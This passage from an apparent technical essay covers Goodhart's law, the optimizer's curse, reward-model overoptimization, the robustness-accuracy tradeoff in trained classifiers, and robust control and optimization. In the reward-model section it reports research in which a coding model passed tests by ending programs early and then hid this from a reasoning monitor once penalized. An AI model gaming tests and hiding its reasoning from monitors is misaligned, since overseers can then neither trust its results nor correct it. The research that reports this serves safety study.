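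The optimizer's curse is weaker when the designs differ a lot in quality, because the designer then usually picks the one that really is best. Smith and Winkler later corrected their figures for this case, but the pattern remained. The curse is also weaker when the estimates have errors in common. If a designer overestimates the number of storms by the same amount for every design, all the designs look worse than they are, and her choice does not change.

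Errors matter when they favor one design over another, and a wrong disturbance model produces many such errors. Suppose two hazards are equally likely and exactly one occurs in each period. As in the three-hazard example, the budget is 1 and the loss from a hazard is 1/*r* − 1. The best design gives each hazard half of the budget, which makes every loss 1. But the designer has only a short record, from which she estimates that one hazard has a probability of 80 percent and the other 20 percent. She is equally likely to overestimate either hazard, so her estimates are right on average.

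She gives two thirds of the budget to the hazard that seems more common, which makes the losses 0.5 and 2. She expects an average loss of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8, but the real average is 1.25. If she had chosen this division before seeing the record, she would have estimated an average loss of 0.8 half of the time and 1.7 the other half, which average to the correct 1.25. Her estimate is too optimistic only because she uses the same record to choose the design and to estimate its losses.

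Comparing more designs can still be worthwhile. Suppose the true quality of the designs also follows a bell curve, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The best-looking of 10 designs then seems 2.2 standard deviations better than average but is really 1.1 better. With 1,000 designs, it seems 4.6 better but is really 2.3 better, so the real gain roughly doubles along with the overestimate.

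The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how often its errors are very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. When the error follows a bell curve, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values, so past some point a better score indicates a worse design.

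### What the law explains

Goodhart's law fits well when losses come from a disturbance model that was already wrong when the designer used it. It also fits the slender column that is sensitive to imperfections, since the engineer used the strength of a perfectly straight column as a proxy for the strength of a real one.

It is less clear whether later changes count as Goodhart effects. When the most common and the rarest of the three hazards swap probabilities, the expected loss rises from 0.82 to 11.56. Optimization did not cause the swap, so this is not a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the law more broadly as an effect that amplifies misspecification, and the swap fits that description.

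Once a design is fixed, its expected loss is a weighted sum of the disturbance probabilities, so later changes in those probabilities cancel out on average if they are as likely to go one way as the other. They make losses harder to predict but don't make the designer systematically too optimistic. Errors in the probabilities she used to choose the design don't cancel out, because she was more likely to choose a design that those errors made look good.

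Goodhart's law does not explain the heavy tail of losses, which appears even when the disturbance model is exactly right. The designer in the three-hazard example gets the average loss she expected, and that average already includes the occasional large loss, so her proxy and her goal agree.

Heavy-tailed losses do make a Goodhart effect more likely, because they are hard to estimate from experience. Suppose a second designer gives the rarest of the three hazards only 1 percent of the budget instead of 7.4 percent, and divides the rest optimally between the other two. Her expected loss is 1.57, nearly twice the optimum. But in any 20 periods, the rare hazard has an 82 percent chance of not occurring. Without it, her losses average about 0.59 per period, compared with 0.70 for the optimal design. Someone comparing the two designs' records would then probably choose the worse one.

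### What the cost function leaves out

The heavy tail can also become a Goodhart problem if the people who bear the losses do not share the designer's goal. If they are risk-averse, average loss is only a proxy for what they want, even if the disturbance model is accurate. The remedy would then be to minimize something other than average loss.

The control theorist Ben Recht makes a broader argument of this kind about optimal control, in which the designer writes a cost function that assigns a number to every outcome, then calculates the controller that minimizes the total cost. According to Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, a designer who only minimizes cost gets "cheap, fragile garbage". She has to put everything she might care about explicitly into the cost, the constraints or the method of solution. One of his examples is Doyle's controller with almost no stability margin, whose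 objective contained no penalty for errors in the model.

Leaving a quality out of a cost function does not always make a system fragile. A forester who maximizes timber also gets a forest that stores a lot of carbon, even though she didn't include carbon in her calculation. Omitted qualities suffer when they compete with the stated goal for resources. A safety margin nearly always does, because it uses material, time or money and provides no benefit as long as the model is right. Recht himself notes that optimization often provides some robustness, as it does for a regulator that can measure the whole state.

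Writing robustness into the problem also requires the designer to know what to be robust against. In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht (2026) describes a system with several connected control loops, like those for temperature and pressure in an espresso machine. If the only possible error is that the strength of all the loops is off by a common factor, the system can tolerate an error of size 2. If errors can also carry signals from one loop into another, an error of size 0.004 may make it unstable. The same system's apparent safety margin therefore differs by a factor of 500 depending on which errors the engineer thought to include.

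For this reason, Recht thinks real robustness comes mostly from engineering experience, including years of simulation and pilot programs. His argument rests on a few well-understood examples and professional judgment, so it is better evidence that omissions can be dangerous than of how often they are.

### Learned reward models

The problem of omissions is acute for developers of AI language models, because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. Many therefore train a *reward model*, a program that learns from human ratings to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and then optimize the language model to score well on it. Goodhart's law is unusually easy to study in this setting because researchers can measure both the proxy, which is the reward model's score, and something close to the goal.

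Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the effect grows with the strength of optimization. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and optimized language models against these proxies. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimization the true score peaked and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

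One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Let *x* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have drifted from what the language model would normally produce. It rises slowly with *n*, from 1.2 for 10 answers to 2.4 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the true score followed a simple curve:

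gain = *x* · (*a* − *b* · *x*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.38 with a million. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in response to the scores, the logarithm of *x* replaces *x* inside the brackets. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the true score fell.

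Normally distributed regressional error would give roughly the first term alone, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. Something else, such as an extremal effect, must therefore cause the decline. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. A causal effect could arise, for example, if good answers tend to be long because they are informative. A reward model may then learn to favor length, and optimizing against it would produce longer answers that are no better.

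Developers commonly penalize an optimized model for drifting from the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the errors follow a power law with an exponent of 1, so that one answer in a million is scored a million too high. A language model that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for keeping the better of two answers. With bell-curve errors, a one-in-a-million error is less than five standard deviations, so the same change would raise the average score by only 0.005.

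Kwa and colleagues also measured existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, so the penalty may work for those models. Their proof assumes the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that dependence between the two makes no fundamental difference when both have light tails.

Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once language models became capable of manipulating the proxy. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and it learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks, for instance by ending the program before the tests could run. They then penalized the model whenever a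 second AI model found signs of this in its written reasoning. After a lot more training with this penalty, the model still passed tests without solving the tasks, but its written reasoning no longer showed this.

These experiments are good evidence that strong optimization can find the errors in a learned proxy, though the "true" score in Gao and colleagues' work came from another model. They are weaker evidence about power grids or forests, because a reward model scores each answer directly, whereas a disturbance model lists hazards and their probabilities, and the tails of its error distribution may be quite different.

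### When better models outrun stronger search

One counterargument is that models improve too. If the errors in a disturbance model shrink faster than stronger search exploits them, optimization becomes safer over time. In the example with two hazards, if the record is off by 10 percentage points instead of 30, the designer's expected loss is 0.98 and the real one is 1.02, so the gap almost disappears.

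Better statistics also help. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the designer knew beforehand, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". This pulls every estimate toward a typical value, and pulls less reliable estimates more strongly. With suitable prior probabilities, the designer is no longer disappointed on average. If all the estimates are equally reliable and are pulled toward the same value, their order stays the same, so only her expectations change. Her choice can improve when some estimates are less reliable than others, as those for rare hazards are.

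Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026). It can use the whole set of estimates to infer how much the alternatives really differ, but it cannot account for a hazard that is missing from all of the estimates.

The optimist's case is strongest when errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Comparing 1,000 equally good designs instead of 10 slightly more than doubles the amount by which the model overstates the winner's performance, and going from 1,000 to a million raises it by only another 50%. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, about four and a half times as much data offsets a hundredfold increase in designs. With power-law errors and a tail exponent of 2, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically 10 times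 the largest of 10, so the model's errors would have to shrink tenfold to offset the same increase.

More data of the same kind does little against the other variants. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional errors as the easiest to beat and extremal ones as harder to anticipate, because the system's behavior changes sharply with further optimization. A grid operator learns how nearly full lines behave by testing or simulating them in that condition, and records of half-empty lines are a poor substitute. A more accurate record of past break-ins helps a company only until thieves notice which warehouses it has stopped guarding.

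Even if a designer's estimates contain only ordinary random errors, she needs much longer to estimate the probability of a rare hazard than that of a common one. To estimate a probability of 90 percent with a standard error of a tenth of its value, she needs about 11 periods of observation. For a probability of 1 percent, she needs about 9,900, and the probability would have to stay the same throughout.

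## Are trained AI models fragile because they are optimized?

Training an AI model minimizes an average loss, as Carlson and Doyle's forester does, and trained models often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Researchers have proved that minimizing the average loss causes this fragility for some simple kinds of data. In real models, part of the fragility comes instead from too little data, too small a model or a poor training method.

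### Average loss and worst-case loss

A *classifier* is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as photographs to "dog" or "cat". Training adjusts the numbers inside it, its *parameters*, to make the average loss on labeled examples small. The aim is a low expected loss on all inputs of the same kind:

E[*L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*)]

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *θ* the parameters, *L* the loss, and E the average over the distribution of examples. This distribution serves as the disturbance model.

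*Distribution shift* means that the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. This is like sparks starting to land in another part of the forest. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change that someone makes to an input to cause an error, like a fire set by an arsonist who has a map of the firebreaks. In an image, it may alter every pixel by too little for a person to notice.

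The most common defense is *adversarial training*, which minimizes the average of the worst-case losses:

E[max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)]

The maximum runs over all perturbations *δ* that the designer wants to guard against, such as changes of up to 3 percent of the brightness range in each pixel. For each example, the training program searches for a perturbation that causes a high loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Researchers compare a model's *ordinary accuracy*, on unaltered inputs, with its *robust accuracy*, on inputs altered by an attack.

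### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data, no classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy. In their example, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label with probability *p*, for instance 95 percent. Each of the other features is weak because it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of *η* · *y*, only slightly to the label's side of zero.

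Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and *η* is 0.03. A guess based on one of them is right 51.2 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same center, 0.03 on the label's side, but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that minimizes average loss will therefore rely heavily on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, can move the average's center to 0.03 on the wrong side, so that the average gives the wrong label 99.9 percent of the time. The same shift changes the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.94.

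The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is at most *e*, its robust accuracy against an attacker who can shift each feature by at least 2*η* is at most

*p* / (1 − *p*) · *e*

When *p* is 0.95, the factor in front of *e* is 19. A classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent can have at most 76 percent.

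The bound holds because the attack creates inputs that look like natural ones with the opposite label. In 5 percent of unaltered examples, the reliable feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. Following the reliable feature in these examples is an error, so a classifier that is wrong on at most 1 percent of all examples can follow it in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, 95 percent of examples have the same conflict, but the reliable feature is now right. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both cases, so it still follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time and gets at most a fifth of the 95 percent right, which is 19 percent.

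A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points in this example, a small loss like the cautious forester's. More data would not remove this loss, because even the best possible classifier for unaltered inputs is fragile.

### Is the tradeoff inherent in real data?

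Tsipras and colleagues' theorem depends on weak features that overlap almost completely between the two labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found no such overlap in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, every test image differed from every training image of another class by at least 0.220 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually test models on CIFAR-10 with attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.031.

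If images of different classes always differ by at least 2*r*, a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate by assigning each input to the class that contains the most similar image. A perturbation smaller than *r* leaves the input within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from all others, so the classification stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in such data.

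Their proof assumes a classifier with access to every image that could belong to each class, whereas a real one must learn from a sample. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training had 93.8 percent ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Adversarial training changed these to 83.5 and 43.5 percent. The adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93 percent of its training images, so its main difficulty was with new images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to help it cope with new inputs. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one robust training method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasizes the amount of training data.

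The model may also be too simple, as Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. In one of his examples, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label with probability 51 percent and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 features, the sum typically has the same sign as the label and a size of about 2,000, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is almost always right. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that no classifier based on a weighted sum of the features can be highly robust in this example. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes the perturbation and loses no accuracy.

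Robustness can also require far more computation. In another of Nakkiran's examples, one feature contains a faint copy of the label, while the others encode a puzzle whose solution is the label. An attacker can erase the copy, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle, which can take exponentially longer than reading the copy.

Rounding works in Nakkiran's first example because each feature has only two possible values, with a gap between them that the attacker can't cross. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, the weak features vary continuously, so a classifier can't recover the original values. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether real inputs have such gaps. Curated photographs seem to have them, but a blurred picture of a distant animal may fit two labels equally well. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

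Other researchers attribute the fragility to the small number of features that networks use. A University of Iowa (2026) statement about a mathematical study calls this "feature compression". *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020) argued earlier that such compression helps a network handle new examples but exposes it to attacks on the few features it uses. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) links greater compressibility to greater sensitivity in the few directions that dominate a network's calculations. The fragile classifier described by Tsipras and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, even though it uses thousands of features. It combines them all into one average, so an attacker only has to change that number, by shifting every feature slightly in the same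 direction.

### What the 2026 proofs assume

Two theory papers from October 2026 reach seemingly opposed conclusions from different assumptions. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) finds a tradeoff that remains even with unlimited data. Kumano studies simplified versions of the networks behind language models, which learn a new classification task from examples in their input. The features in each task follow bell curves. In the simplest case, the best ordinary classifier gives a feature with mean *μ* and variance *λ* a weight of *μ*/*λ*, while the best robust classifier uses *μ*/(*λ* + *τ*), where *τ* grows with the strength of the attack.

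Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, with both means taking the label's sign. The features are equally informative, but the ordinary classifier has to weight the second one ten times as heavily, so a small shift in it has a large effect. If an attacker can move the input a distance of 0.1, the best robust classifier weights the second feature only 1.6 times as heavily.

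| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 92.1% | 75.9% |
| Best under attack | 87.4% | 83.1% |

Kumano proves that with enough layers, tasks and examples, adversarial training approaches the best possible robust accuracy on every task of this kind, while standard training does not unless all the informative features have the same variance. In tests on photographs from the Caltech-256 collection, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 percent and raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 percent. The proof applies only to bell-curve data and tasks that share underlying means and variances, but in those cases it shows that a shortage of data is not the only cause of the tradeoff.

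Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, show that there is a limit to how far robustness can shift the decision boundary when the classifier may have any form. The decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with the other. If an attacker can move an input by *ε*, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance proportional to √*ε* of the best ordinary classifier's boundary, or proportional to *ε* if the ordinary boundary is smooth. The result requires the probabilities of the two labels to vary continuously and cross cleanly at the boundary.

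This result describes where the boundary lies, so it does not directly give an error rate. To reach the same accuracy from a finite sample, Morris and colleagues need a number of examples that grows as somewhere between *ε*^(−1.5*d*) and *ε*^(−3*d*), where *d* is the number of values in an input. With an *ε* of 0.1 and inputs of only 10 values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, that is on the order of 10^15 to 10^30 examples.

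Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers all classifiers, though Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The two results are still compatible because Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the attack shrink, while the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' example is always at least twice as large as the signal in each weak feature.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds on a "law of robustness" that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved for a broad class of data. A smooth model, whose output never changes steeply, needs at least about *n* · *d* parameters to fit *n* noisy examples of *d* values each, many more than a model needs just to fit them. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the minimum is about 150 million parameters. The paper proves that if a smooth model fits noisy training examples too closely, its robust loss must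 be higher on new examples than on the training examples.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the tradeoff between robust and ordinary accuracy to how adversarial training treats images close to the decision boundary. When they weakened the perturbations of these images during training, robust accuracy hardly changed but ordinary accuracy improved. They report that a training method based on this finding gives a better combination of the two accuracies than 4 standard methods and 14 related ones. All the comparisons are with other robust methods, so the results suggest that the tradeoff can be reduced but do not show that it can be eliminated.

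### Longer training and later changes

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict text from a very large collection, and *fine-tuning* then adapts it to a task such as following instructions. More pretraining improves the model's predictions, but it can also make the model easier to damage during fine-tuning.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, including one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and one trained on 3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version was better before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3 percent lower than the other on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent lower on science questions. Its overall results after fine-tuning were about the same as those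 of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the noisy models' performance first improved with longer training, then got worse. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models with fixed settings.

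A simple network shows how this can happen. It learns patterns in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength *σ* reduces the loss by *σ*², but random noise in the parameters then adds *N* · *σ*, where *N* depends on the amount of noise. If *N* is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 reduces the loss by 4 and noise adds back 1, for a net reduction of 3. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 reduces the loss by only 0.04 and noise adds 0.1, for a net increase of 0.06. Without noise, learning the weaker pattern still reduces the loss, so training continues past the point where the model is most robust to noise.

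The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which were also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A common rule recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Three trillion tokens is 150 times that amount for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only about 21 times for one with 7 billion. Larger models might therefore show the effect after more training, but these experiments do not establish whether they would.

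The damage also depends on how abruptly the second stage begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B while gradually replacing the pretraining loss with the loss for the new task. This reduced the deterioration, and on one of two instruction datasets the version with the most pretraining performed best. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining data throughout also helped. With either method, developers can avoid much of the damage without shortening pretraining, but they need extra computation and access to pretraining data.

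### More data, larger models and longer reasoning

Larger vision models tend to cope better with altered images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The alterations included changed colors, overlaid shapes, blur and artistic renderings of the same objects. They took the images each model classified correctly and measured the share it got wrong after alteration.

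The error share was on average 3.2 percentage points lower in models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower in models with ten times as many parameters. But the larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, the reduction was only 0.5 points for ten times the data and 12.5 points for ten times the parameters. Data quality also seemed to matter. The most robust model, with an error share of 10.3 percent, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and two models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse.

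The models also differed in design and training method, so these figures do not show the effect of size alone. The tests did not include attacks that use a model's internal calculations to search for its worst errors, so they are better evidence about distribution shift than about a determined attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

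Giving a model more computation when it answers can also help, for example by having it write out its reasoning first. Earlier work found that longer reasoning protected a model against many text attacks but lowered the success rate of image attacks only slightly, from 46 to 39 percent. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the altered input reasonably well. They compared three related models that answer questions about images, using 200 attacked images with 30 possible answers each.

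| Model | Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

These gains are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 percentage points is only six images. McDonald and colleagues got a clearer result when they repeated a protective instruction five times in the prompt and counted the steps that a search program needed to find a successful attack. The average rose from 25 to 63 steps for the model with extensive adversarial training, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with none. Size alone did not replace robust training, since reasoning raised a 90-billion-parameter model's accuracy on attacked images only from 27.0 to 27.5 percent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier,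 and the more capable models of late 2026 may respond differently.

### How far the comparison with the forest holds

In a trained model, the scarce resources are parameters, examples and computation. The closest equivalent of a firebreak is the space between the training examples and the decision boundary. Adversarial training widens this space, and the law of robustness implies that widening it for every example takes far more parameters than fitting the examples.

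Trained models most resemble HOT systems in their sensitivity. Springer and colleagues added noise to models' parameters, in effect applying Carlson and Doyle's rough test for a HOT system, and the models that had trained for longer deteriorated more. Because they compared models of the same size at different amounts of training, this is the most direct evidence here that optimization itself increases fragility. However, they tested changes to the models' parameters, not unfamiliar inputs.

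In Kumano's theorem, if all the informative features have the same variance, the classifier that is best on average is also the most robust. This parallels the forest, where evenly distributed sparks lead to equal stands. Fragility appears when conditions are uneven and the optimal design is tuned to the differences.

The theory's tradeoff applies to a fixed budget, so it is consistent with the finding that larger models are often both more accurate and more robust. In the three-hazard example, raising the budget from 1 to 1.2 lowers the expected loss from 0.82 to 0.52 and the largest loss from 12.49 to 10.24. A fair test of the tradeoff would therefore compare models with the same parameter count, training data and computation.

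Unlike the optimized forest, real networks are rarely optimal, even for their size. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to robust training, both ordinary and robust accuracy rose, so the network had not yet reached the highest ordinary accuracy possible for its size and data. Some of the fragility of trained models therefore comes from incomplete optimization, and better training can reduce it without lowering average performance.

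The heavy tail of losses has no established equivalent in trained models. Accuracy counts every mistake as one error, whether a model confuses two breeds of dog or overlooks a pedestrian, so a few very large losses among many small ones would not show up in it. No theorem about the tradeoff derives a distribution of losses either. Researchers could look for a heavy tail by grouping inputs by how common they are in the training data and testing whether the loss grows with rarity as a power law. The damage from a mistake would still depend on where people use the model.

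## How far can robust control and robust optimization repair the problem?

Robust methods can remove much of an optimized design's fragility to errors that the designer is able to describe, often for a small loss of nominal performance. Instead of optimizing for a single model, the designer specifies a set *U* of possibilities and chooses the design that does best in the worst of them:

minimize over designs: max over possibilities in *U* of the loss

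In H-infinity control, *U* contains errors in the model of a feedback loop. In robust optimization, it contains possible values for the numbers in a calculation, and in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), it contains probability distributions. Adversarial training has the same form, and its *U* contains altered versions of each training input.

### Worst-case control

LQG control, which can leave a loop with almost no stability margin, minimizes an average over disturbances with known statistics. *H-infinity control*, which George Zames introduced in 1981, instead minimizes the largest amplification at any frequency:

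minimize over controllers: max over ω of |*W*(ω) · *S*(ω)|

*S* is the sensitivity function in Bode's integral. The designer makes the weight *W* large at frequencies where disturbances matter most. Bode's limit still applies, but the controller avoids a high peak in *S* that would leave the loop close to instability.

A similar calculation finds the controller that tolerates the largest error in the model. Suppose the real system's response differs from the model's by at most *δ* at every frequency, and the error adds no new instability. If *K* is the controller's response, |*K* · *S*| measures how strongly the controller acts when a disturbance arrives. The loop is guaranteed to stay stable if |*K* · *S*| is below 1/*δ* at every frequency. *Fragility problem revisited*, by Moreira and Basilio, gives an example with an unstable system. The controller that minimizes the peak of |*K* · *S*|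 has a peak of 12, so the loop tolerates any error smaller than 1/12, or 0.083. A similar controller that other researchers had picked arbitrarily has a peak of 15, which guarantees stability only for errors below 0.067.

### Are robust controllers themselves fragile?

These guarantees cover errors in the model of the system but not errors in the controller. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (1997), Keel and Bhattacharyya examined optimal and robust controllers from the published literature and reported that minute changes in the controllers' coefficients could make the loops unstable. In their most extreme example, a controller for a magnetic suspension seemed to tolerate a change of only about 10^(−13) percent.

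In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä argued that engineers already knew of the problem and had methods for dealing with it. He blamed the fragility on textbook examples with unrealistically simple objectives and on poor ways of writing down the controllers. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all his points in a reply published with his criticism.

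Moreira and Basilio later recalculated the examples, and their results mostly favor Mäkilä. The magnetic suspension's controller has 14 coefficients, which range in size from about 1,500 to 8 × 10^17. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated the coefficients as a single vector and measured the smallest destabilizing change relative to the vector's length. That change cut the smallest coefficient by 80 percent and left the others practically the same, but it was tiny relative to the whole vector because the vector also contains coefficients many trillions of times larger. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient change by the same percentage, the loop stayed stable under changes of up to 6.58 percent.

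Another controller really was fragile. Its designers had maximized how far the loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable, and the limit was about 3.5 times the intended value. But a 0.35 percent fall in gain or a 0.14 percent error in the controller's coefficients was enough to make the loop unstable. Rounding errors in ordinary digital arithmetic are far smaller than that, but electronic components with a tolerance of 1 percent would not be accurate enough. When Moreira and Basilio minimized the peak sensitivity for the same system, the loop stayed stable with gains between 0.75 and 1.50 times the intended value and with coefficient errors of up to 14.2 percent.

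The original objective had protected the loop against too much gain by sacrificing protection against too little. Changing the objective fixed the problem, as Mäkilä had said it would. Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still holds in a weaker form, because a controller that is robust to one kind of error may have hardly any tolerance for another.

### Robust optimization over a set of data values

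Many planning problems are *linear programs*, in which a computer chooses quantities to minimize a cost within a set of constraints. The cost is a weighted sum of the quantities, and each constraint limits another such sum. The weights often come from measurements or forecasts. An optimal plan usually meets several constraints with nothing to spare, so a small error in a weight can make the plan violate one of them.

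*Robust optimization* requires the plan to satisfy every constraint for all data in the set *U*. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) formulated this for a broad class of problems, and A. L. Soyster had studied a simple case in 1973. Suppose a constraint requires Σ *a*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ to be at most *b*, and each weight *a*ⱼ may be off by up to *δ*ⱼ. In the worst case, every error goes in the harmful direction, so the plan has to satisfy

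Σ *a*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ + Σ *δ*ⱼ · |*x*ⱼ| ≤ *b*

The added sum is a safety margin that grows with the quantities in the plan, so it discourages plans in which very large terms nearly cancel. The new problem is still a linear program, so it is hardly more difficult to solve.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested robust optimization in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, using 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs. They randomly changed the weights in the inequality constraints by up to 0.01 percent, except for simple numbers such as 1 or 1/2, which probably describe a problem's structure. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) report in *Robust optimization* that in 13 of the 90 problems, these changes made the original optimal plan violate some constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value.

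A constraint in a problem called PILOT4 shows how this happens. It requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, the positive part of the sum is about 104,958 and the negative part about −104,935, which leaves exactly 23.4. If the true weights in the negative part are all 0.1 percent larger in magnitude than the plan assumes, the real sum is about 105 lower, a shortfall of 450 percent of the requirement. The 2002 survey attributes this shortfall to errors of 0.01 percent, but the quantities in the plan imply errors of 0.1 percent.

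In these problems, plans that could withstand errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. Plans that could withstand errors of 1 percent worsened it by up to 10 percent in some cases.

The same survey describes a truss, a framework of bars, that a computer designed to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A different load only 1 percent as large produced 17 times the compliance, which is the work a load does in bending a structure. A robust design allowed for stray loads of up to 10 percent of the main one. Its compliance was only 0.24 percent higher than the original design's under the main load, and at most 0.3 percent higher than that same baseline under any load in the set. The original design's compliance could exceed 3,360 times the baseline.

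Robustness reduced performance more for an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. Its designer chooses the strength of each ring to send a nearly uniform signal within a narrow cone and as little as possible elsewhere. The best design had a stray signal of at most 0.018, compared with about 1 inside the cone. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the strengths, the stray signal rose to between 97 and 536. A robust design kept it at about 0.065 and still worked with errors of 2 percent. Without errors, however, its stray signal was 3.6 times the original design's.

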